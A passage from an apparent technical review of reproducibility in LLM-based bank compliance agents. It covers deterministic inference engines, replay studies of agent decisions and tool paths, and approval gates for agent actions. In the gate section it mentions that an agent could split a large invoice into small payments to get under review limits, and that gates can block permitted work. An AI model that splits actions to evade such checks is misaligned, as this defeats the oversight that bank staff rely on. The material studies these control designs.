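On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode matched in every comparison, as did SGLang's mode with the FlashAttention 3 kernels. With the Triton kernels, SGLang's mode matched in all the batch and chunk comparisons and in 13 of the 14 that involved reuse, but in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between writing and reading. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, both engines produced mismatches in all four categories. The table shows how many of the total pairs matched on Gemma.

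| Engine and attention kernels | Batch | Chunks | Writing and reading | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

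Some of Gemma's layers look back only over a limited window of recent text. The FlashAttention 3 kernel checks an upper bound on text length for the whole batch to determine whether to apply that limit, and the result changes how it divides the work. A long document in someone else's request can therefore alter the arithmetic for the bakery's alert, even in deterministic mode. SGLang's Triton kernels have a different problem because they use one algorithm to process a prompt and another to write an answer, and the two round differently.

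Qin and colleagues describe the mismatches as limits of scope, not necessarily bugs. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3. For one listed model that also uses limited windows, vLLM left out the test that compares writing with reading. A bank should therefore treat the list as part of the specification and test its own model with its own settings.

Qin and colleagues compared only logits and did not report whether any output text changed. Most of the mismatches probably didn't change the next token, since a small shift matters only when the top tokens are nearly tied. That would reconcile their results with LMSYS's tests, which counted distinct output texts. The comparisons that involve reuse are the most relevant to an auditor, because the engine may still have held the text of the agent's earlier calls when the agent handled the bakery's alert, but may have discarded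 it to make room for other requests by the time of a rerun six months later.

The Duke researchers built an engine, also called Vosti, to meet their definition. It chooses its kernels at startup, based on the model and the hardware, and never changes them to suit the current batch. It reuses stored text only after checking that every token matches. The researchers also wrote a proof that a computer can check. One part shows that the logits at each step depend only on the request's own tokens, and the other shows that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order whether it handles a token alone or with others. The engine and its model code are about 14,000 lines long, and the proof is about 65,000. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly, so the researchers also tested Vosti on seven models, and all 5,488 comparisons matched.

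Vosti generated answers 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. In a simulation of agents holding six-turn conversations, it finished 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast. SGLang's deterministic mode was faster than Vosti, so a bank would give up some speed to get Vosti's stronger guarantee. The bank would also have to choose a fairly small model, because Vosti runs on a single GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models.

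### What providers offer for their newest models

A bank that rents its model cannot control any of this, and the newest models give it fewer settings than older ones did. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature from a request unless they have turned off the model's reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not let developers turn off reasoning, so neither accepts a temperature. Three smaller or older models in the family still do. The same rule applies to the setting that returns the probabilities of the chosen tokens. Without those probabilities, a bank cannot tell whether the model chose "close" by a wide or narrow margin. The guide does not mention seeds, so it gives customers no reason to assume that OpenAI's older offer of "(mostly) deterministic" outputs extends to GPT-6.

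Anthropic withdrew its sampling controls within about a year. Its *Release Notes* for August 2025 show that Claude Opus 4.1 still accepted either a temperature or top_p, a setting that limits the choice to the most likely tokens. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, tells developers in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that neither setting has any effect on Claude Opus 4.7. Ignoring a setting is worse for an audit than rejecting it, because the bank's log would show that it requested temperature zero but not that the model ran at some other temperature.

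Customers also cannot easily tell whether a model's name always refers to the same version. Claude Sonnet 4.5's identifier, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, includes a date, but those of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 do not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the default snapshot, the version customers get unless they request another, as "gpt-6-astra". A provider may well keep the version behind an undated name fixed, but customers cannot confirm this from the name.

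Even if the model stays the same, the provider can change the software that picks its tokens. On 3 November 2026 Anthropic announced that text from three models already in use, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. Such watermarks usually work by nudging the choice between likely tokens. Anthropic also warns that text from Sonnet 4.6 may lack the mark if the request changes the temperature, which suggests that the software adds the mark as it picks tokens. If so, the same request could get a differently worded answer in November than it did in October, under the same model name. An auditor would need the release notes as well as the bank's requests and answers to know why.

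An outside auditor would also have trouble repeating the bank's requests exactly. Several new Claude models return their reasoning in blocks that the agent has to send back with its next request, and these blocks work only in the account that produced them or in one linked to it. If an auditor uses an unlinked account to send a stored request containing blocks from Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's service removes the blocks before they reach the model and answers as usual, without an error message. The auditor could easily mistake the result for a fair rerun.

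### When the model is gone

Providers also withdraw models much sooner than a bank is allowed to discard its records. Anthropic plans to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own service on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in the model's identifier. According to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, Amazon's cloud service has offered GPT-6 Astra since 8 September 2026 and will keep it until at least 8 September 2027.

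Suppose the bank's agent used GPT-6 Astra through Amazon to close the bakery's alert on 7 October 2026, and the bank must keep the file for five years. Amazon's commitment covers the first eleven months. If the model becomes unavailable after that, nobody can rerun the decision for the remaining four years. The bank could give the old file to a newer model, but a different verdict would not show that the original was wrong, since Han found that verdicts on the same cases changed between releases of Claude Opus.

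A bank that uses an open model can keep the weights indefinitely, but even with vLLM, SGLang, CoRun or Vosti, it still needs to keep the old software and GPUs to repeat a run exactly. A bank that rents its model can instead log every model output and tool result on the day of the decision, then reconstruct the run from that log without running the model again.

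## Replaying bank compliance agents

The engine tests compared text and logits. A bank also needs to know whether an agent that handles the bakery's alert a second time reaches the same decision, and whether it makes the same tool calls. Raffi Khatchadourian of IBM has studied this in three papers since November 2025, the first written with a colleague, Rolando Franco. All three assume that a bank examiner may want to see an old decision run again. The first paper claimed that small models are deterministic and large ones are not. The third paper's main finding was that agents often reach the same decision by different paths. By then, Khatchadourian had corrected or dropped many of the earlier results.

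### Two outputs out of sixteen

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested five models on three financial tasks: answering questions about the annual reports of three American banks, turning plain-language questions into database queries, and writing short client messages with a required disclaimer. None of the tasks let the model choose its own tools. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs. The table shows how many outputs were identical at temperature zero.

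| Model | Parameters | Questions on reports | Database queries | Client messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 | 8 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | over 40 billion | 56.3% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

GPT-OSS-120B's score of 12.5% represents two of 16 outputs, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 36.0%. For a model that scored 100%, the interval is 80.6% to 100%, so its outputs might still differ in almost one run out of five. But the difference between two and sixteen outputs is far too large to be due to chance.

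The cause of this variation is less certain. Khatchadourian and Franco attribute it to model size, and describe the variation of very large models as "an emergent property of model architecture". They advise banks to use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for credit decisions and regulatory reports. But their results don't fit this explanation well, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama did as well as the smallest models on two of the three tasks. The experiment also never varied size alone. Unlike the other models, GPT-OSS-120B is a mixture-of-experts model that reasons at length before it answers, and both features give rounding differences more chances to change the output.

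The best counterexample, which the paper itself cites, is a model almost twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B that Thinking Machines Lab made repeatable by replacing its kernels. The second paper of the series, *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), contains another. Its March 2026 version puts the 8-billion-parameter Granite in the most consistent class when it ran on a local machine, but in a class with 50% to 90% consistency when it ran at the same size on IBM's cloud service. In the first paper, it had scored 100% on that cloud service.

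The authors work for IBM, which makes Granite and could benefit from the advice to buy small models. Alibaba's Qwen scored just as well, so this conflict of interest does not make the measurement wrong, but it is a reason to want an independent replication before a bank chooses a model by its size.

### The decision and the path

The second paper moved from single answers to agents and introduced the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH), a program that gives an agent the same case several times, records every tool call and scores the runs. The cases are invented. In the compliance task, the agent receives a transaction alert much like the bakery's. It can check the sanctions list, fetch the customer's profile and calculate a risk score, and must then escalate, dismiss or investigate the alert. In the data-operations task, it receives an error in a bank's data and must repair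 it automatically, escalate it or quarantine the data. The tools are mock-ups that always return the same result for the same call, so any variation between runs comes from the model or its server.

DFAH scores the decision and the path separately. If dᵢ is the decision in run i, and the first of N runs stands for the original record, then

decision determinism = (number of runs with dᵢ = d₁) / N

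Action determinism is the same fraction, computed for the ordered list of tool names without arguments or results. Khatchadourian also uses a stricter version of both measures, which counts a case only if every run agrees, because an examiner who picks several old decisions will expect all of them to reproduce. If each decision has a 95% chance of reproducing, the chance that twenty all reproduce is only 36%.

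The "faithfulness" in the name is a third score, the share of claims in the agent's explanation that match the evidence it retrieved. A fixed rule compares words, names and numbers, because a language model judge would add its own variation. In a check of 100 explanations, the rule agreed with human reviewers 89% of the time. A high score shows that the explanation fits the evidence, but not that the agent made its decision for the reasons it gave.

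The first version of the paper, in January 2026, used simulated agent runs. The March version replaced them with measured runs and reported the results below on the strict measure, with ten cases per task and eight runs per case. "Correct" means that the agent's most frequent decision matched the author's label for the case.

| Model | Task | Same decision every time | Same tools every time | Correct |
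|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Compliance | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Compliance | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Compliance | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Compliance | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Data operations | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Data operations | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

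Claude Opus 4.5 called the same tools in the same order on all ten alerts, but changed its decision on one of them. A later revision of the paper, which covers 2,957 executions of the compliance and data-operations cases, reports the reverse in case DQ-001, where the agent took different actions but gave the same label. An examiner who compared only the labels would count that rerun as a success, even if one run had checked a repair before approving it and another had not.

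Qwen was perfectly deterministic but wrong on six alerts out of ten. A program that dismissed every alert would be just as deterministic and right more often, because half of the full set of 50 alerts are labelled "dismiss". Across 21 combinations of model and task, the correlation between determinism and accuracy was −0.11, with an interval from −0.49 to 0.31. That interval is too wide to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction, but the result gives a bank no reason to treat determinism as a sign of accuracy, or accuracy as a sign of determinism.

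Khatchadourian nevertheless recommends that banks start with the deterministic models and then train them to be more accurate, arguing that nobody can trust an accuracy figure for an agent whose decisions vary, because its next run may differ from the one the bank tested. This overstates the difficulty. Variation makes testing more expensive, but a bank can still estimate how often the agent is right by running it more times on more cases, just as it can estimate the error rate of a team of analysts who sometimes disagree.

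### Three runs or eight

The strict measure depends heavily on the number of runs. Suppose an agent gives one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, independently each time. The chance that k runs all agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

This is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight, so a bank that ran the same agent three times per case would report a much better result than one that ran it eight times.

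The third paper, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), ran rented models three times per case and local models eight times. Claude Sonnet 4 was unanimous on at least 42 of its 50 cases, compared with only four of ten data-operations cases in the March results. The number of runs may explain much of the difference. An agent that gives its usual label 94% of the time will be unanimous on about 83% of cases over three runs and 61% over eight. With only ten cases, getting four instead of the expected six could easily be chance.

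To check whether the unequal numbers of runs had distorted the comparison between local and rented models, Khatchadourian repeatedly drew three of each local model's eight runs at random. The local models' results hardly changed, so the extra runs do not explain why their paths were more stable. That stability may well come from running with a fixed seed on a local machine.

### Same decision, different evidence

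The third paper appeared in July 2026, and Khatchadourian has extended it since. It replaces the comparison with the first run by a comparison with the most common result. For any feature x of a run of case c, such as its decision or its path, the agreement over N runs is

A(c) = (number of runs with the most common value of x) / N

The average over all cases is the decision agreement rate when x is the decision, and the trajectory agreement rate, or path agreement, when x is the path. If two of three runs close the bakery's alert and the third escalates it, decision agreement for that case is two thirds. If all three follow different paths, path agreement is one third, the lowest possible score for three runs.

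The main test used two commercially hosted models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Each model handled 50 compliance cases and 50 data-operations cases three times, for a total of 600 runs. The results depend on how much of each run's path one compares.

| What has to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
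| Tool names and arguments, in order | 51.5% | 45.0% |
| Tool results, in order | 54.3% | 56.9% |

A full path consists of tool names, arguments and results. The mock tools always returned the same result for the same call, so including the results did not change the agreement rates, which stayed at 51.5% and 45.0%.

These averages make the paths look steadier than they were, because a case scores one third even when all three runs differ. With Claude Sonnet 5, all three runs followed the same full path in at most about 18% of cases but reached the same decision in at least 82%. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the limits are 27% and 85%. In most cases, then, an auditor comparing the three complete records would find that the runs reached the same decision by at least two different paths.

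In case DQ-003, the agent changed its search term between runs and retrieved different evidence. Comparing only the tool names would have missed this, so the comparison should include the arguments too. If two runs closed the bakery's alert after different policy searches, their files could cite different clauses, and only one clause might justify the decision.

Some of Claude Sonnet 5's differently worded calls returned the same information, since its tool results agreed 12 percentage points more often than its calls did. For GPT-5.6 Terra the difference was under three points, which suggests that a changed call usually returned different information. Khatchadourian acknowledges that no independent expert has judged which of the changed paths would have been errors in a real bank. A changed path may not be an error, because two competent analysts may also look up different things before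 they agree.

Ten of the 600 runs lacked a required field, and a rule set in advance excluded all three runs of any case with a defective record, so 570 runs remained. This left Claude Sonnet 5 with 44 of its 50 data-operations cases, one fewer than the planned minimum. Khatchadourian therefore presents the figures as a description of these cases, not a formal test. The paper's public files contain only summary figures for these runs, so outsiders cannot inspect DQ-003 or recalculate the rates from the original records.

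The older runs in the same paper show a similar pattern among rented models. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on 94.3% of decisions and 73.3% of paths, even though paths were compared only by tool names. Four models run on local machines had almost no gap, with both rates at about 98% or higher. Across all eight models, 627 groups of repeated runs reached a unanimous decision, but the tools or their order varied in 122 of those groups (19.5%).

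Two other local models, one of them IBM's Granite 3.3, agreed on almost every decision without calling a single tool. On the compliance cases, Granite decided whether to escalate a transaction without looking at the sanctions list. Measuring only decision agreement would not have revealed this. The fault may lie in how the test program presented the tools, and Khatchadourian leaves both models out of the path figures.

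A newer, smaller Granite model repeated an error. In a separate set of runs testing whether records are complete, the instructions required the agent to escalate any accounting difference of 1,000 cents or more. The model was given a difference of 2,000 cents three times, and each time it followed the same path and chose "investigate" instead of escalating.

### Corrections between the papers

Several of the corrections concern the test program, which had the same faults an auditor would look for in a bank's agent. The second paper reports a temperature of zero for all its agent runs. Khatchadourian later audited the code and found that requests to Anthropic had omitted the temperature, so the Claude models had run at the provider's default, although the stored records listed zero. The runs that the third paper's first version attributed to Claude Opus 4.5 also came from a different model,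 Claude Opus 4. Complete logs of decisions and tool calls would not have revealed either mistake, because both were in the description of the system being logged.

The temperature error weakens the results for the older Claude models, since random sampling may have caused much of their variation. It does not explain the variation in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ran at temperature zero. Across just 44 compliance cases, Gemini's runs agreed on 88.6% of decisions but only 75.0% of paths.

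Another fault affected the decisions themselves. When the program could not find a decision in the agent's answer, it filled in the last label on its list without recording it. Three unreadable answers would count as three identical decisions. Nobody knows how often this happened. By Khatchadourian's calculation, the gap between decisions and paths could disappear for Gemini 2.0 Flash if the program had filled in 16 of 300 labels, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro if it had filled in 18 of 132. The newer runs with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 do not have this problem, because the program now rejects answers it cannot read.

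The same fault may have affected an odd result for Claude Sonnet 4, whose most frequent decision was "quarantine" in 49 of the 50 data-operations cases. An agent that gives nearly every case the same label will be consistent regardless of what it reads. "Quarantine" is also the last of the three labels in the paper's list. If the program used that order, some of those decisions may not have come from the model.

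Khatchadourian also withdrew every result from a third task, on investment limits, because its invented portfolios contained inconsistent totals and labels. This removed 2,612 runs, and other exclusions, mainly of the two models that called no tools, left 4,157 of the original 8,127. Khatchadourian also withdrew the figures showing which evidence the agents had consulted, because a later round of logging had overwritten some tool results, most often when decisions differed. An early division of models into "pattern matchers", "stable executors" and "trajectory divergers" was dropped as well.

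The claim about model size was also dropped. The first paper based a compliance rating on it, and the second still sorted models into classes by number of parameters. The current version of the third says that its experiments can compare whole configurations but cannot attribute the differences to a model's architecture. In these experiments, the local models were mostly small and ran with a fixed seed, while the rented models ran on servers that the author did not control. A bank that wants to know whether its agent behaves the same way on repeated runs has to test that agent on the service it will use.

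### Do changed arguments matter?

An independent study also found that agents vary more in the arguments they pass to tools than in which tools they choose. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact, scheduling a meeting or adding up the value of an inventory. Each model did each task ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. All runs used temperature 1.0 and mock tools that returned fixed results.

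To measure how similar two paths were, Yagubyan counted the tool names that would have to be added, removed or replaced to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer path, and subtracted the result from 1. If one run on the bakery's alert makes all five calls and another skips the policy search, the similarity is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. Under Khatchadourian's path agreement, the same two runs would count as different. Because the similarity measure gives partial credit, the average of 0.87 in Yagubyan's tests does not contradict the lower rates in *DFAH-Bench*. Corresponding calls had, on average, 69% of their argument values in common. The final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

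The two authors disagree about what a change in a tool's arguments means. In Yagubyan's tests, tasks with more consistent tool sequences succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the rest, while consistency of arguments had no clear relation to success. Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless. Many of the changes were trivial, such as "alice" for "Alice" in a search that ignores capitalization.

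The scoring limits this conclusion. A run counted as correct only if it called every required tool, so an agent that sometimes omitted one lost marks for both consistency and success. The test checked only the most important arguments, against expected patterns. The lack of a clear correlation also does not show that changed arguments are harmless. When an office assistant sends an email, a different search term may not matter as long as the email reaches the right person. But a compliance file has to show the evidence for the decision, so DQ-003 is the more relevant example for compliance work.

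Clearer instructions improved consistency more than changing the model did. Agreement on arguments was 0.52 for deliberately vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", and 0.72 for the other tasks. The choice of model had no statistically clear effect on arguments, although it affected the sequence of tools. A bank may therefore gain more by writing down which records an agent must check before closing an alert than by continuing to look for a steadier model.

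Variation between runs can also signal that an agent is likely to be wrong. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that require searching for facts. The models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs. Agents were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they followed at most two sequences, but only 41% to 65% of the time where they followed four or more. The difference remained after adjusting for question difficulty. A bank could run the agent several times on each alert and send the alert to a human if the agent's actions vary too much. This would cost several times as much and would not catch an agent that makes the same mistake every time.

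Yagubyan proposes a simpler check that compares only the first two tool calls of each run with a reference path. In those tests, 60% of the differences between runs began within the first two steps. In the bakery's case, the first two calls fetch the customer's file and past transfers. The sanctions check comes third, so a run that left it out would pass.

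## Fixed workflows and checks before an agent acts

A bank can stop its agent from skipping the sanctions check by not letting the agent choose which steps to run. In the design most often proposed for regulated firms, ordinary code runs the steps in a fixed order, and the model makes only the judgments that code cannot, such as whether past transfers explain a new one. A proposed action must pass an approval gate before it reaches a system of record (the database that holds the official version of an account or case file). JurisTech's loan workflow follows this pattern.

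### One payment from proposal to execution

Thatikonda (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describes a typical version for software developers but does not test it. The agent cannot change anything itself. It fills in a request, which goes to a policy gate and, if the risk is high enough, to a human reviewer. A separate program, the executor, then carries out the action.

Suppose the bakery's bank also runs an agent that pays invoices for business customers. A trading company abroad has billed the bakery €9,500, and the agent proposes to pay. With limits invented for this example, the payment goes through five stages:

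1. Schema check: the agent must fill in a form with fixed fields for the two accounts, the amount, the currency and the invoice number. The program rejects the form if a field is empty or the recipient's account number fails its checksum.
2. Permission rule: the program checks that this agent may make transfers from the bakery's account, and that the bakery has approved this recipient.
3. Amount limit: the agent may pay up to €5,000 on its own and no more than €20,000 a day in total. A payment of €9,500 therefore needs a person's approval.
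4. Human approval: an employee sees the payment, the invoice and the rule that sent them to her, and approves the payment under her own name.
5. Execution: the executor, which alone holds the password to the payment system, makes the transfer and logs the result.

The form also includes an idempotency key, a code that lets the executor recognise a repeated request, so that a lost reply does not lead to a second payment. This works less well for agents than for ordinary programs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a model rewrites its request when it retries, so a key based on the first request may not match the second. They also warn that an agent restored to an earlier state can send a payment again. A bank can reduce the risk of duplicate payments by having code derive the key from the invoice number.

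Stages 1 to 3 are ordinary code, so the same form always gets the same result, but that result can be wrong. Thatikonda's sample program gives each request a risk score and sends scores of 20 or more to a person. Its table of risky actions has no entry for transfers. By its rules, a transfer of $9,999 marked "internal" scores 10 and needs no review, while one of $10,000 scores 30 and does. An agent could also split a large invoice into small payments, each of which passes. For this reason, Thatikonda recommends limiting the total number of actions, just as the daily limit in the example caps the total amount.

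*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes a stricter gate for financial agents. Software first translates the bank's written policy into Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. The gate then tries to prove that each proposed action satisfies every rule, and blocks the action if it cannot. The proof covers only the rules as coded, so it would not reveal a mistake in the translation.

Thatikonda warns that reviewers who must approve every action start to approve out of habit, and therefore sends them only the riskier ones. Mandl and colleagues suggest placing gates according to how easily someone can check a result and undo its effects. Code can accept the result automatically if both are easy, but they recommend human approval or not using a model if neither is.

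In the worked example, a coding agent adds a check of account numbers to a payment service. Seven conditions determine whether the bank accepts the new code. They are set in advance, and the agent cannot change them. Of three hypothetical runs, two meet all seven conditions with different code, and the third fails because it uses an unapproved software library. The conditions do not cover account numbers typed in lower case, so one accepted version might reject a number that the other allows.

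### The arithmetic of twenty steps

If each of twenty steps succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, all twenty succeed in about 82% of runs (0.99²⁰). With 69 steps, fewer than half of runs succeed. A fixed workflow reduces the number of steps the model can get wrong. If ordinary code handles fifteen of the twenty steps and makes no mistakes, only five uncertain steps remain, and about 95% of runs succeed.

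Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this formula assumes every step has the same, independent chance of success and the model never corrects an earlier mistake. They tested models on a simple task, keeping a running total while looking up one number at a time. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first step, but by the fifteenth more than half of its runs contained a mistake. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier steps, models made more new mistakes. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, and one of them, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single response.

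The 82% figure can therefore be too high for one agent and too low for another. Failures can also cluster. If they all come from the same difficult 1% of invoices, 99% of runs succeed, but the failures always affect the same customers.

A check after each step changes the calculation. Suppose it detects nine failures out of ten, and the agent then gets a second try that also succeeds 99% of the time. The chance of success per step rises to

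0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.9989

and about 98% of twenty-step runs succeed. If the workflow stops at a detected failure instead, 82% of runs still finish correctly, about 16% go to a human, and an error slips through in fewer than 2%. The gain from retrying depends on the second try being independent of the first. A model that misread an ambiguous invoice will probably misread it again.

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and found that the agents were poor at catching their own errors. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough to fix the problem in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. The researchers favour independent checks of the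 evidence that agents leave unused. However, a language model, Claude, classified the runs, and because the study covered only failed runs, it cannot show how often checks succeed.

They also found a fault in the ordinary code. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a provider's content filter stopped the model that directed the others, and the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written. It is therefore optimistic to assume that the fifteen coded steps never fail.

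### Whether fixed steps make runs repeat

In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian tested a fixed workflow on 50 invented accounting cases. Two small models running on local machines, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, each handled every case eight times. Each case required the same four operations, covering the internal record, the external record, the policy and the difference between the records. The agent then had to reconcile the records, investigate or escalate. Khatchadourian excluded Qwen's eight runs on one case because they had formatting errors. The remaining 792 runs formed 99 groups, one for each model and case, and within each group the decision, the final text and the full path were identical.

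The rented models that chose their own tools repeated their full paths only 45% to 52% of the time, but the fixed steps may not explain the difference. In Khatchadourian's older tests, Qwen 3.5 and a Gemma 4 model also ran locally but chose their own tools. Each model's runs still agreed on at least 99.8% of decisions and tool sequences, although those tests did not compare arguments. No comparable test has run the fixed workflow on large rented models.

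*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) made a more direct comparison by running the same models with and without constraints. The models calculated expected losses on twelve loans, four of them deliberately invalid, and classified ten contract clauses. Both tasks had four steps: load, validate, calculate or classify, and report. In the constrained version, code fixed the order, allowed one tool per step, checked each result and limited the number of retries. Another version added a requirement that the model submit its plan in a fixed format before calling any tool. The table shows how many of 100 runs had a complete record, including the plan, that exactly matched the most common one.

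| Task | Model | No constraints | Fixed steps | Fixed steps and checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses | Qwen-2.5-7B | 91 | 93 | 98 |
| Contract clauses | Qwen-2.5-7B | 79 | 68 | 100 |
| Loan losses | Gemma-3-27B | 42 | 55 | 100 |
| Contract clauses | Gemma-3-27B | 56 | 38 | 100 |

Fixing the steps made two of the four results significantly worse. Dhage traced this to the plan the model wrote in its own words before starting. A run that planned to "load_document" did not match one that planned to "Load Document", even if both called the same tools and produced the same report. Successful runs almost always used the same tools and steps and produced the same output, with or without constraints.

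The jump to 100 is less impressive than it looks because, in the last version, the program recorded its own standard form of the plan instead of the model's wording, which had been the main source of mismatches. The paper's abstract reports 100 for all four combinations, but its results show 98 for one because the model twice failed to call a required tool.

The checked plan used 15% to 17% fewer tokens than the unconstrained agent. Qwen finished 14% to 25% sooner with it, but Gemma took 41% to 47% longer, possibly because it rewrote its plans more often. Dhage, an independent researcher, tested only tasks in which the next step is known in advance. But in the bakery's alert, the agent's next lookup may depend on what it has just found.

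### What a check on the final action misses

A gate that checks only the proposed payment can approve it even when the agent prepared it carelessly. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) measured how much this matters on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. An agent built on GPT 5.4 attempted every task four times. The telephone company's policy prescribes the order of troubleshooting steps, but many of these steps change nothing in the company's own systems, so a gate that checks only such changes misses them.

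With no guard, the agent solved 19% of the telephone tasks on all four attempts. A check on each proposed change raised this only to 20%, while PolicyGuide raised it to 61%. PolicyGuide turns the policy into a map of required steps and uses code to track where each request stands. Before each reply to the customer, a second model processes the conversation and sends the agent the required step that is still missing. Across the three businesses, the average rose from 42% to 62%.

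PolicyGuide would not be strict enough for payments. It intercepts only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that ignores the correction and immediately repeats the request can still make the change. It also relies on a model to decide whether a step is complete.

Kang and colleagues also tested a gate made of ordinary code on the airline tasks. It raised the success rate from 87% to 97% on tasks where the agent had to refuse a forbidden change, but lowered it from 43% to 21% on tasks where the agent had to make a permitted one. A gate can therefore appear safe because it stops the agent from making permitted changes as well as forbidden ones.

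### When the gate is itself a model

Some rules are hard to write as code, so developers are tempted to let a second model approve the agent's actions. Mandl and colleagues point out that the gate then becomes probabilistic too. Khatchadourian tested two such gates in a simulated bank with 698 policy documents, where an assistant serves simulated customers. The experiment compared three arrangements:

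- Code only: ordinary code checked the form of each proposed change and whether a policy was present.
- Written judgment: after the same checks, the assistant's own model, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, wrote a decision to allow the change, block it or send it for review.
- Multiple choice: after the same checks, a commercial model called Jev picked one of the three options and gave each a probability.

Each arrangement had 270 runs, three for each of 90 tasks. A run succeeded if it met the benchmark's criteria for completing the customer's task.

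| Gate | Successes | Known outcomes | Unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 121 | 260 | 10 |
| Written judgment | 81 | 263 | 7 |
| Multiple choice | 70 | 263 | 7 |

The unknown outcomes, which come mainly from malformed responses and communication failures, cannot change the order. If all seven unknown runs with the multiple-choice gate had succeeded, that gate would have 77 successes, still fewer than 81. The written-judgment gate could reach at most 88.

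The order might be different on other tasks. Khatchadourian planned a statistical test of the two model gates that required complete outcomes on all 90 tasks, but only 77 had them. On those 77, the multiple-choice gate's success rate was 3 percentage points lower than the other's, with an interval from 7.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

The experiment also cannot show which arrangement is safest. A task can go unfinished because a gate rightly stopped a forbidden change or because it wrongly stopped a permitted one, and no independent expert judged which changes should have gone ahead. Khatchadourian has not released the data from the banking tests, so outsiders cannot make that judgment either.

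Much of the shortfall came from a size limit, not from the models' judgment. If a proposal and its supporting documents exceeded 90,000 bytes, the program withheld the change without sending the proposal to the gate's model. This happened to 259 of 916 proposals with the written-judgment gate and 222 of 864 with the multiple-choice gate. The program labelled these cases "review", but there was no human reviewer. The assistant could only try again, and the third refusal ended the run. With the written-judgment gate, 71 runs ended this way, and in 67 of them none of the refused proposals had reached the gate's model. A bank with staff to handle the long cases might get quite different results.

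To test separately whether the two model gates followed explicit rules, Khatchadourian created 108 situations with known answers and presented each one three times. In one, a bank stops accepting customer referrals after 15 September 2025. The gate should allow a referral on 13 September, block it on 17 September and ask for review if the date is unavailable.

| Result | Written judgment | Multiple choice |
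|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the gate's own most common answer | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Agreement with the rule | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Situations with three wrong answers out of three | 9 | 46 |
| Allowed although evidence was missing | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |
| Blocked although permitted | 0 of 106 | 40 of 107 |
| Allowed although forbidden | 2 of 103 | 0 of 106 |

The gate that gave the same answer more consistently followed the rules less often. It approved a third of the requests with missing evidence, and a bank choosing by repeatability would have picked it. Some of its errors matter less, because answering "block" when the correct answer is "review" still stops the action, and it never approved a forbidden request. Khatchadourian wrote the rules and situations, and no independent expert checked the labels. The percentages exclude a few unusable answers, but counting them either way would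 leave the gap above 25 points.

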